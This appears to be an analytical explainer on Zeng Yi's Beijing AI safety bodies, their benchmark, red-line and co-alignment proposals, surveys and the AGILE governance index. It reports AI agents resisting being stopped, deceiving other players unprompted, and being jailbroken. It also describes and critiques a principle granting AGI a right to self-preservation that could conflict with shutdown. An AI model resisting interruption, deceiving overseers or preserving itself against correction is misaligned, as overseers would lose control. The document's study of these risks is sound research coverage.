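# Zeng Yi and Beijing's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence

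## Zeng Yi, CLAI and Beijing's AI safety institute

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI, 远期人工智能研究中心) is a research centre in Beijing that works on the long-term risks of advanced AI. Its founder and director is Zeng Yi, who made his career at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute. Zeng also runs several other bodies, including the city of Beijing's AI safety institute, and largely the same people write for all of them. Their work includes opinion surveys, tests of how safely AI models behave, and the AGILE Index, which scores countries on how they develop and govern AI. Zeng has also argued for AI safety at the United Nations. He appears in English-language papers as Yi Zeng, a name he shares with a virologist who died in 2020 and with a researcher at a US university who publishes on jailbreaking language models.

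### From brain simulation to long-term risk

Zeng came to AI safety through his work on building human-like intelligence. He joined CASIA in 2012, according to the entry *曾毅* in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and has led a project there called BrainCog since June 2013. He describes BrainCog in *Research Interests*, on the project's site, as a platform of brain-inspired neural networks for simulating the brains of different animal species. Its long-term aim is to understand how human intelligence works and how it evolved, and to build AI on the same principles. In a research statement reproduced by Baidu Baike, Zeng calls reaching and then surpassing human-level intelligence the ultimate goal of AI research, and adds that researchers must attend to risk, safety and ethics on the way. He later warned about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain),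 though he has spent more than a decade on one version of the project he warns about.

Zeng was also working on ethics by 2019, when his team published the Beijing AI Principles. A Tsinghua University profile lists him as director of a centre on AI ethics at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed institute, and deputy director of CASIA's centre for brain-inspired intelligence. He also sits on a national committee on AI governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes that committee as a high-level body that helps shape Chinese policy, so Zeng had a connection to government well before he had a safety institute. His own page now lists AI safety, ethics and governance first among his research interests and brain-inspired models third.

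It is unclear whether Zeng still works at CASIA. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) introduced him as a researcher there. Nine months later, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report he co-led, listed him under Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing's safety institute, but not the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An earlier report from the same programme, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, had listed him under the Academy. He appears to have moved to Renmin, but an author list alone cannot confirm that he has left CASIA.

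### CLAI and the bodies around it

CLAI existed by March 2023, when Zeng signed *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), a survey of Chinese opinion, as its founding director. His co-author, Kang Sun, signed as a research fellow there. CLAI's exact founding date, legal form, headcount and funders have not been established. It is also unclear whether CLAI is a registered body with its own money or a name under which Zeng's colleagues publish one kind of work. Judging by its name and its surveys and essays, its purpose appears to be to study strong AI and how people might live with it.

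Zeng's ethics work at CASIA has a clearer institutional affiliation. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance names CASIA as its host and describes itself as a cross-cultural centre with supporters in several countries. It plans to compare the AI principles that governments and companies have issued, build tools that help developers spot ethical risks, and design AI models that behave ethically. Its partnerships include a China-UK research centre and a network on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The centre does not state its funding, but public money presumably covers at least part of the cost, since the host is a state institute.

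The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment is the most technical of the group. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI that is much smarter than people in line with human intentions and values. CASIA leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Liu, a professor at Beijing Normal, is the laboratory's deputy director. The city unveiled the laboratory at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, as part of a "matrix" of organisations working on AI safety. Zeng is its director, according to Responsible AI UK's profile *Professor Yi Zeng*, which also lists his posts at CASIA, the ethics centre, CLAI and Beijing's safety institute. It is unclear how the partners share the laboratory's costs.

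The safety institute is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI. The Liu Chao Lab's website describes it as a "new type of research and development institution" supervised by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. This supervision makes municipal funding likely but does not prove it, and no figure for the institute's budget has surfaced.

These bodies have different hosts and supervisors, but they draw on one team. The clearest evidence is the author list of Tong, Zhao and colleagues' *ForesightSafety Bench*, a large safety benchmark from February 2026. Of its 21 authors, 20 list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, 20 list the Key Laboratory, and 18 list Zeng's BrainCog Lab at CASIA. Seven list "Long-term AI", which appears to be CLAI under a shorter name, and all seven also list the Key Laboratory. Both contact addresses, including Zeng's,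 are at Beijing-AISI, but Zeng's slides for a talk called *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* end with a CLAI email address.

The overlap between these institutions goes back to the start. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports a survey that CLAI and the CASIA ethics centre ran jointly, and the ethics centre published it. In September 2024 Zeng published another essay on the ethics centre's website, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), which he signed as director of Beijing-AISI. Kang Sun's entry in the March 2023 survey comes closest to suggesting that CLAI has staff it does not share. A paper that lists CLAI, the Key Laboratory and Beijing-AISI therefore represents one research group's view rather than agreement among three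 independent institutions.

### Beijing-AISI

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that researches and tests the safety of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the think tank IAPS, groups the institutes' core functions as technical research (which includes testing models), standards and international cooperation. According to Singer and colleagues, the British institute began with about £50 million a year and later employed more than 100 people.

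China had no national AI safety institute in 2024, but its two largest cities set up their own bodies. Shanghai's government opened a laboratory for AI safety and governance on 8 July. Several bureaus of the Beijing government followed with Beijing-AISI on 3 September, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that follows and convenes work on AI safety.) Zeng became the institute's dean, with Wei Kai as his deputy. Wei runs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that was already running its own safety tests. His appointment linked the city's institute to a central ministry.

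Beijing-AISI was ambitious from the beginning. It hosted Britain's AI safety institute for a meeting in October 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* interpreted its choice of abbreviation as part of a contest with Shanghai to become the national body. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of 2024, there was no further news from the Shanghai laboratory by the end of that year. Beijing-AISI had a head start because it started with a research team. Within a month of its launch, it was named alongside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and CLAI on *Jailbreak Antidote*, a paper on trading safety against usefulness by adjusting a small part of a language model's internal activity as it runs.

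Beijing-AISI says that it monitors risks, tests models and builds safeguards, and that it is developing "Safe AI Foundational Models" with partners. It has no known power over what companies release. China's cyberspace regulators have that power. They must get access to a public chatbot or image generator before its launch and can refuse to register it. By mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could say only that the institute "appears to carry out" safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models.

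### ForesightSafety Bench

The February 2026 benchmark shows much more of the institute's technical work. Its name echoes 前瞻 ("looking ahead"), a word in the institute's Chinese title that the English title omits. Tong and colleagues argue that existing safety tests concentrate on known hazards, reuse one another's data and miss dangers that have yet to appear. Their benchmark covers 94 narrow risk categories, which they call dimensions, grouped under 20 headings in three tiers.

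The "fundamental" tier has seven headings. Six concern content: privacy, illegal use, false information, physical and psychological harm, hate, and sexual material or material involving minors. Each has five dimensions. The seventh, risky agentic autonomy, concerns AI that acts on its own. It covers reward hacking (scoring well by gaming the measure of success), unsupervised behavior, resistance to interruption, harmful side effects, and robustness to attack or unfamiliar conditions. The "extended" tier adds robots and other embodied systems, AI in science, manipulation and deception in social settings, environmental effects, and catastrophic and existential risk, including self-replication and loss of control. An "industrial" tier applies the tests to eight sectors, from healthcare to government services.

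The team tested 22 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and the Chinese families DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, first with ordinary prompts and then with five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The Beijing municipal institute ranked 18 of them and rated the Claude models of the US company Anthropic safest overall, with DeepSeek and GPT close behind. Gemini and Llama models were less steady under attack. Llama looked robust when the team asked for harmful material directly, but jailbreaks raised the share of successful attacks several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude, while the share for Claude sometimes fell.

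The differences between kinds of risk are more informative than the ranking of the companies. Nearly all the models did well on harmful content and on the industrial tests, but much worse on autonomy, science, embodied systems, social behaviour and existential risk. As agents, some kept pursuing a goal after humans told them to stop. In strategic games they deceived other players without being told to. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models against familiar kinds of harmful request, often at the level of wording, and have done far less about newer dangers. That fits the pattern, but the comparison between models does not test it.

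Another of their conclusions goes further than the evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, proved more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. They take this as support for a general trade-off between reasoning ability and safety, but it is a comparison of only two models from one company. Anthropic's models were among the most capable of their time and still topped the safety ranking, which suggests that a developer's choices in training matter at least as much. The "tens of thousands" of data points and results are also spread over 94 dimensions, which leaves only some hundreds for each. And because the ranking is relative, the top model is safer than the others on the list but may still not be safe.

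Beijing-AISI's latest large publication, a World Internet Conference report of November 2026, uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. Zeng led the programme behind it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and was in the writing group with his colleague Lu Enmeng, who also worked on the benchmark. Most countries had suitable institutions on paper but were weaker at testing models, checking compliance and assigning responsibility. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report covers only civilian uses and is cautious about extreme risk, given Zeng's interests. It ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes catastrophic risk as poorly understood and in need of assessment in advance.

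### CnAISDA, the national network

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, became China's national institute instead of Beijing-AISI, although Zeng had been promoting something similar. Singer and colleagues report that he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that a slide from his speech that September presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The second name is an exact translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) also describes an older website with the same Chinese name, first archived in September 2024, which named no people or organisations. The timing suggests a possible link with Zeng's proposal, but nobody has shown who ran the site.

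CnAISDA launched in February 2025. Its website was online by 6 February, and it held its first public event on 11 February, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The host institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reported the event the next day in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). A study of the network by Singer and colleagues also dates the launch to February. The study was published in June 2025, the other date sometimes given for the launch.

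Beijing-AISI's two heads, Zeng and Wei Kai, belong to CnAISDA through their other employers, although the institute itself was not listed as a member. DigiChina copied the names of eight member institutions from CnAISDA's website in February 2025, including CASIA and CAICT but not Beijing-AISI. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counted both Zeng and Wei among the leaders on the same website, Zeng as a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Wei as a member of CAICT. Why the organisers left out Beijing-AISI is unknown. Singer and colleagues argue that the network form spared the government from picking a winner among rival institutions, and admitting one city's would-be national institute might have undercut that. CnAISDA is centred at Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number.

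The network's role in 2025 was to represent China abroad. According to AI Frontiers, it had no staff or budget of its own and did no testing. But an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, confirmed that it had government backing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, it hosted panels with foreign experts, and Chinese companies renewed voluntary safety commitments under its name, this time without DeepSeek.

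CnAISDA's role at the end of 2026 is harder to establish. At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. That September, the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that a new world AI body would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. It is unclear whether this has happened. Contributors to the World Internet Conference report of November 2026 include people from Tsinghua, Peking University and CAICT, all members of CnAISDA, and the report names Beijing-AISI as one of the institutions leading the work, but it does not list CnAISDA itself.

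## Proposals and surveys on long-term AI risk

Zeng's published work on long-term risk began with one clause in a 2019 list of principles. By 2025 he and his colleagues were proposing to give superintelligence its own moral sense and to change human values at the same time. CLAI also surveyed people in China about their views on strong AI and on pausing its development.

### The Beijing AI Principles

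Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University and CASIA endorsed them the same day. Most of the fifteen principles concern issues such as privacy, bias and employment. The last, "Long-term Planning", encourages research on the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental task. It also calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial, but doesn't describe any. The principle doesn't require anyone to stop or test anything, but through the document, leading Chinese universities and state institutes publicly agreed that superintelligence deserved study.

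Another principle requires AI research to conform to human values, treating those values as fixed. Zeng later dropped that assumption. The beginnings of his alternative are in the 2019 text, which recommends governing AI with a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" but does not define the phrase. By November 2020, Zeng was listing this as a separate school of thought, alongside Stanford's human-centred AI and Berkeley's human-compatible AI, in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020).

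### What humans and AI would owe each other

CLAI published a set of rules for symbiosis in January 2023, two months before its survey on strong AI appeared. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) describes a future "sustainable symbiotic society" in which humans, other living things and advanced AI live together and adapt to one another. This society has at least nine kinds of member, including animals, plants, artificial versions of both, and "digital humans" copied from natural ones. The paper includes AGI and superintelligence, which it defines as alive, but excludes today's AI, which it classes as a lifeless tool. It offers no test for whether a machine is alive, although the rights it gives to AI depend on its being alive.

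AGI and superintelligence would have to avoid harming people or standing by while people come to harm, obey the law, respect privacy, and equal or exceed humans in empathy and altruism. Their designers should also give them consciousness and emotions, on the view that a conscious being makes safer decisions. Humans would owe AI privacy, dignity and freedom from discrimination, along with new laws suited to a mixed society. They must not threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence as a group for humanity's benefit, unless human existence is at extreme risk. Humans and AI would write the society's rules together.

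Under the "Existence Protection" rule, AGI and superintelligence need to preserve themselves as long as this does not endanger others, unless they break the law and a legal decision goes against them. This is hard to reconcile with the team's later safety work, because an AI that protects its own existence may resist a shutdown, and ForesightSafety Bench treats resistance to interruption as a hazard. The legal exception would allow a shutdown as a penalty, but it does not clearly allow one as a precaution when engineers only suspect a fault.

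Zeng asks humans to change their values partly because he expects a superintelligence to be able and willing to revise a value system built around humans, so he sees little hope of holding it to conventional values. He also thinks humans set an example, and that if they cannot live in harmony with existing life, a superintelligence is less likely to live in harmony with them. In his slides, Zeng calls aligning AI with human values "relatively easy" compared with aligning humans with the future, because AI that can evolve adapts faster than human minds do.

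Even if the forecast is right, it does not follow that people should move towards whatever values the AI develops. Alignment research tries to prevent powerful systems from diverging from human values. Zeng and his co-authors do not say how to tell whether people are making moral progress or giving way to a stronger party.

### Red lines before harmony

Zeng puts prevention first in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, the talk those slides accompany. The slides are undated, but they list the Chinese AI Safety Network among his affiliations, so the talk probably dates from mid-2024 or later. He worries that AI that can evolve could exploit human limitations, change its own goal, or deceive and destroy people before they notice. His central prohibition is "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control", which applies to people as well as machines because people could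 hand over control voluntarily. On the same slide, he also asks whether human control is "bringing us catastrophe".

The slides link to a more detailed CLAI paper, *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. In it, Zeng, Guan and colleagues divide a catastrophe into three steps: something triggers a fault, the AI begins to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. They then look for rules that would interrupt the sequence.

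- AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight. This lets people react quickly to a fault, and the authors call it the foundation for the other rules.
- AI must not help anyone act against masses of people without their consent. This is meant to filter out dangerous triggers, and it covers mass surveillance and manipulation as well as attacks.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as power, healthcare and financial systems, unless human operators authorise it. This slows the spread of harm.
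- AI must not independently research weapons of mass destruction or technologies without a clear benefit to humanity. The authors do not derive this rule from the three steps.

The first rule forbids even the capability to mislead overseers. The models that deceived other players unprompted in the team's own benchmark probably have that capability already. Zeng and colleagues concede that their rules need more work. They have not defined the "critical decisions" over which humans must keep control, for example, and they would allow some mass actions that society approves.

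They present the red lines as a backup in case an AI's inner values fail. The next question is how to give an AI good inner values.

### Super co-alignment

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines control and harmony in one scheme. Eight of its sixteen authors list both the Key Laboratory and Beijing-AISI as affiliations. A grant from the Beijing Major Science and Technology Project supported the work.

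Their definition of superalignment requires superintelligent systems to "remain aligned with human (compatible) intentions and values". They start from OpenAI's definition, which concerned how such systems could follow human intentions, but adding "compatible" leaves room for values that no human yet holds. They also describe an "ultimate" superalignment, in which humans, AGI and superintelligence design a common set of values and all align themselves to it. Researchers can at least try to test whether a system follows human intentions, but it is much harder to say what would count as failure if the standard itself can change.

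The authors think current methods will not scale. Developers commonly train models on human judgements of their answers, but people cannot judge work they do not understand. Another approach uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, a GPT-2-level supervisor brought out much of GPT-4's ability. The authors object that a strong model could deceive a weak supervisor, and that a real superintelligence might see no reason to keep learning from one.

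Their first remedy is better external oversight. Automated tests would search for cases where a system's values depart from people's. Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, would then help engineers find the cause and correct it precisely instead of retraining blindly. The safeguards would change as AI grew more capable and human morality developed, with the help of algorithms that try to track and predict moral progress. Humans would keep the final decision. Yet the authors also want the AI to "automatically reconstruct safety boundaries" through its own reasoning, and they do not explain how that fits with the inviolable red lines they ask for elsewhere.

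The second remedy, "intrinsic proactive superalignment", would work from inside the system. It starts with a sense of self: perception of its own body, accumulated experience, knowledge of its abilities and awareness of how its actions affect others. The system would build on this to develop theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want, and affective empathy, the ability to respond to another's state as if it were its own. Moral intuition is supposed to grow out of these abilities, followed by moral reasoning and altruistic behaviour. The idea comes from mammals, whose care for offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and groups. The paper proposes starting now, while AI is still controllable, much as one teaches a child.

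Each remedy is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. Oversight sets limits and gives priorities in moral dilemmas, where an AI's own idea of justice may not match what people want. Empathy gives the AI a reason to respect those limits.

The paper reports no experiments of its own. It cites two earlier studies by team members, one of them *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). According to the paper, the agents in these studies used their own experience to empathise with others, and put others first when interests conflicted. Zeng's slides list work on individual components, including robot self-recognition in a mirror and a model of the rubber-hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel a fake hand as their own. This research suggests that simple versions of the components can be built, but it cannot show that they would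 stay benevolent in a system far more capable than its makers.

### Would self-awareness and empathy make AI safe?

The main objection is that understanding a mind is different from caring about it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) defines an empathetic agent as one that models the mental states of others, and notes that it could use what it learns to cooperate or compete, depending on its objectives. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a more everyday version of the problem. In that study, 63.6% of an AI's guesses about people's values fell within one point of their own ratings. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", where the memory and awareness of values that make an AI feel helpful are used to persuade people.

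Self-awareness by itself evidently does not guarantee good conduct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports self-awareness in misaligned models, although awareness of one's own behaviour is much less than the sense of self that Zeng's team has in mind. Some of the distinguished scientists in CLAI's 2021 survey named self-awareness among the reasons strong AI might threaten humanity.

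Zeng and colleagues accept part of this. They write that an AI could use theory of mind to escape oversight through deception and manipulation, and they cite evidence that language models can already induce false beliefs in others. They answer that a system with affective empathy would have a motive to avoid causing harm because it would feel another's harm as its own.

That would answer the objection if engineers knew how to build it and check that it was there. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) discusses a related method, which brings a model's internal representations of itself and others closer together. The method can produce behaviour that "appears to be aligned", but it rests mainly on intuition and depends on finding the right representations. A deceptive system would also appear aligned. The comparison with mammals is also incomplete, because it traces their morality partly to fear of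 exclusion and desire for approval, and a superintelligence that needed nobody would feel neither unless its designers put them there.

The authors also reply that empathy would not work alone. They would combine it with fixed constraints and real-time human oversight, and they admit there would be "no guarantee" of harmony. But they also argue that superintelligence will outgrow human oversight. If so, the outcome would depend on the AI's inner values when people could no longer check them. Instilling empathy early helps only if it survives later changes to the system, and Zeng's own slides list AI that evolves to change its goal as a long-term risk. Machine empathy is worth researching, but the paper doesn't justify relying on it.

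Zeng's public remarks in 2026 were more cautious than the paper. In China Daily he called AI that develops its own empathy and altruism an "ideal vision", and said that superintelligence might be "super-malevolent" instead of "super-altruistic". At the World Peace Forum in Beijing that July, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he said that no way of building AI would ever make it completely safe, and that people should never let it make their decisions. He also described AI as a tool for assisting humans. This fits the symbiosis principles if he meant present-day AI, but the principles treat AGI and superintelligence as partners with rights.

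### What people in China told CLAI

For CLAI's first survey, Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Of the respondents, 68.41% thought strong AI, which Zeng and Sun defined as AGI and superintelligence together, posed an existential risk, yet 77.13% wanted it developed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them held both views.

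In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. CLAI and the CASIA ethics centre then put a second survey online, an anonymous questionnaire that 566 people had answered by 4 April. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published only percentages for the main question.

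| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all large models | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.51% | 167 |

These answers add up to 93.12%, and the report does not account for the other 39 people. Supporters of some kind of pause outnumbered opponents by only 14 people. Far more respondents, 90.81%, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for every large model used in social services, including 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. But the question left out the costs of these frameworks and who would enforce them, which made it easy to say yes.

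The respondents were self-selected, so their answers cannot be assumed to represent Chinese opinion, and a margin of error would mean little. People with strong views about the letter may have been more likely to respond. The respondents also probably knew more about AI than most people did at the time. About 92% had already heard of giant AI models, and 85% had used products based on them.

The report also contains mistakes. It gives 45.71% in one place as the share of the pause's opponents who worked in fields related to large models, and in another as the share of people in those fields who opposed the pause. The second version fits the numbers. Thirty-two opponents in a group of 70 is 45.71%, and a group of 70 also fits the 81.43% support for mandatory frameworks reported among these practitioners. No whole number out of the 173 opponents gives 45.71%. If the second version is correct,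 large-model practitioners made up less than a fifth of the opponents rather than nearly half. The report also attributes one opinion to 0.15% of participants, which would be less than one person.

A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. They recruited through online forums open only to current students, so they knew more than CLAI did about who was answering, though these students were not typical of the country. Of the students, 35.16% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI and 43.29% opposed it, whereas CLAI's respondents split almost evenly. The difference may come partly from the questionnaires, since CLAI let people answer that a pause would not work. As in CLAI's survey, rules had much more support than a pause, and 85.3%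 of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

The two groups seem furthest apart on existential risk, though they were asked different questions. Only 17.32% of the students worried that AI in general could eventually threaten the human race, while 68.41% of respondents to CLAI's 2021 survey saw such a risk from strong AI, meaning AI at or above human level. Corvino and Li misread CLAI's forecast when they reported that about 90% of its respondents expected strong AI only after 2120. That figure, 89.08%, counts everyone who chose any date, including those who expected strong AI much sooner.

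## How the AGILE Index ranks countries on AI governance

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, gives each country a score from 0 to 100. CLAI and the CASIA ethics centre launched it in February 2024, and Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory joined them for the second edition. The index's design principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". Zeng, Lu and colleagues explained in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (2024) that AI can harm society if governance is too weak, and that governance that is too strict can hold back innovation.

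The team averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into four pillars, and pillars into an overall score. Each pillar therefore counts for a quarter of the score, and a dimension counts for more if its pillar has fewer dimensions. The weights in the 2025 edition are as follows.

| Pillar | What it covers | Dimensions | Weight of each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development level | AI research, infrastructure and industry | 3 | 8.3% |
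| Governance environment | Recorded AI incidents; general quality of government | 2 | 12.5% |
| Governance instruments | Strategies, governing bodies, principles, impact assessment, standards, laws, international participation | 7 | 3.6% |
| Governance effectiveness | Public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusion, openness, research on governance | 5 | 5.0% |

Under these weights, the number of AI incidents matters three and a half times as much as all of a country's AI legislation, because it makes up a whole dimension by itself. Incident databases include only reported incidents, so a country can score better on this measure because its press reports fewer of them.

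### The 2024 and 2025 editions

The first edition covered 14 countries with 39 indicators in 18 dimensions. The United States came first with 72.3 points and China second with 68.5, followed by Singapore, Canada, Germany and Britain. South Africa came last with 34.4.

The second edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), expanded the comparison to 40 countries, with 43 indicators in 17 dimensions. China moved into first place and the United States fell to second. No 2026 edition has surfaced. In July 2026, an index from Fudan University in Shanghai, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), still used the 2025 edition for comparison.

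### From raw data to a score

The 2024 edition includes a worked example, based on how many important machine-learning systems each country had built. The United States had 255 and China 44, and the average for the 14 countries was 32.1. The team converts such figures to a common scale with this formula:

25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's figure, μ is the average for all the countries and σ measures how widely their figures are spread. An average country gets 50, and the team sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 100 to 100. Both editions call σ the variance, but the results in the example require the standard deviation, which is 67.0. China's score is 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0 + 50, or about 54. The formula gives the United States 133, which becomes 100.

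One very large figure pushes the other countries' scores close together. Japan, with two systems, scores 39 at this stage, only 15 points less than China, which has 44 systems. To spread the scores out, the team uses what it calls percentile-fit normalisation, which sets the top scorers aside and repeats the calculation for the rest.

Zeng and colleagues do not give the constants for the later rounds, but the published figures fit a simple pattern. Countries that score above 75 in the first round keep their scores, and only the United States scores that high. The other 13 average 15.0 systems, with a standard deviation of 20.1, and the second round scores them on a smaller scale, using 37.5 in place of 50 and 18.75 in place of 25. China's score becomes 18.75 × (44 − 15.0) / 20.1 + 37.5, or about 65, which matches the published result. Two more rounds on still smaller scales place the weaker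 countries, and Japan ends up with 15. The method distinguishes small producers well, but it hides the size of the lead held by the United States, which had built almost six times as many systems as China.

The team then averages this score with a second one, for the number of systems relative to the size of the economy, to avoid penalising small countries. The result is one of four indicators in the research dimension, which is one of three dimensions in the development pillar. In the total score, China's count of AI systems therefore has a weight of about 1/96 and contributes roughly 0.7 points. These figures exclude a further adjustment that re-centres many dimensions on an average of 50. Dimensions based on surveys or policy checklists keep their plain averages. For AI incidents, the team subtracts the score from 100 so that more incidents produce a worse result.

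The 2025 edition estimates missing data. If a country's figure is available for the previous year, the team multiplies it by the average growth across all countries. Otherwise it fills the gap from the country's other scores, first within the same indicator, then the dimension, then the pillar. This assumes that a country would score about as well on the missing measures as on those with data. The assumption matters most for public opinion. The indicator for trust in AI relies on an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, so at least eight of the index's 40 countries must have an estimated score.

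The conversion also makes scores relative to the other countries in the sample. Adding 26 countries changes the averages, so a country's 2024 and 2025 totals are not directly comparable.

### How the index scores AI laws

The team scores laws and policies with fixed marks instead of the formula. A country gets 100 for a comprehensive national AI law in force, 50 for a public draft or a law that has passed but not taken effect, and 0 otherwise. Binding executive orders count as laws. EU members get 100 because of the EU's AI Act. South Korea got 50 because the law it had passed was not yet in force, and Indonesia got 0 because it had plans but no public draft.

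Two more indicators, each scored either 100 or 0, cover laws on particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, and data-protection rules that apply to AI. Outsiders can check most of these marks, which is a strength. But a strict law that regulators enforce gets the same 100 as a vague one that everybody ignores. Some items on the checklist also don't distinguish between countries. For example, all 40 got full marks for having published a national AI strategy.

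### Governance or capability?

The development pillar measures how much AI a country produces. Since it counts for a quarter of the total, a country can raise its governance score by filing more patents or building more data centres. The effect is easy to see in the average pillar scores that Zeng and colleagues give for the high-income and middle-income countries in the sample.

| Pillar | High-income | Middle-income | Effect on the gap in totals |
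|---|---|---|---|
| Development level | 48 | 24 | +6.00 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −0.25 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | +5.00 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −0.75 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | +10.00 |

The AI development pillar accounts for six of the ten points between the two groups. Without it, the averages would be about 57 and 52, and the gap would shrink by almost half.

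The effectiveness pillar also partly measures capability, because countries score higher for publishing influential open models, contributing to popular software projects and writing papers on AI governance. It does not measure whether rules changed what companies did. It does include public trust in AI, which is higher in China, Indonesia and Thailand than in Sweden or the United States, but this may reflect optimism about technology rather than effective governance. In 2024 China had the highest effectiveness score of the 14 countries, at 82.

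The total also does not show whether a country's governance keeps pace with its AI development, which is the index's own principle. A country that scores 90 on development and 40 on each of the other three pillars would get 52.5, while one that scores 50 on all four would get 50, even though the first country's governance has fallen behind. A country with little AI and few rules would satisfy the principle but finish near the bottom.

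Zeng and colleagues come closer to their principle when they sort the countries into four types. "Governance Shortfallers", such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, have developed AI faster than the tools to govern it. "Governance Overachievers", including France, South Korea and Canada, have strong institutions and instruments but lag in AI research. "All-round Leaders" do well on everything, and "Foundation Seekers", such as India and South Africa, score low throughout. This grouping is more useful than the ranking because it at least identifies a mismatch, but it still can't establish how much governance a given level of AI requires. A development score of 60 means a country is above average, while an instruments score of 60 means it meets roughly 60% of the criteria, and there is no reason to think the two are equivalent.

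Press coverage has mostly treated the total as a measure of governance. *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (Asia News Network, February 2024), a republished China Daily story, made this claim in its headline, although Zeng and colleagues attributed China's high score partly to its level of AI development. *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (World Economic Forum, 2025) was more careful about rankings and valued the index for revealing gaps, but it also put middle-income countries over 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in "regulatory implementation capacity". The index has no measure of that name, and the gap between the two groups on governance instruments is 20 points.

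### Why China overtook the United States

Zeng and colleagues attribute the United States' fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation. As an example, they cite the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which the 2024 edition had counted as a national AI law. They write that the United States scored lower on that indicator because the order was gone and new legislation was still in preparation.

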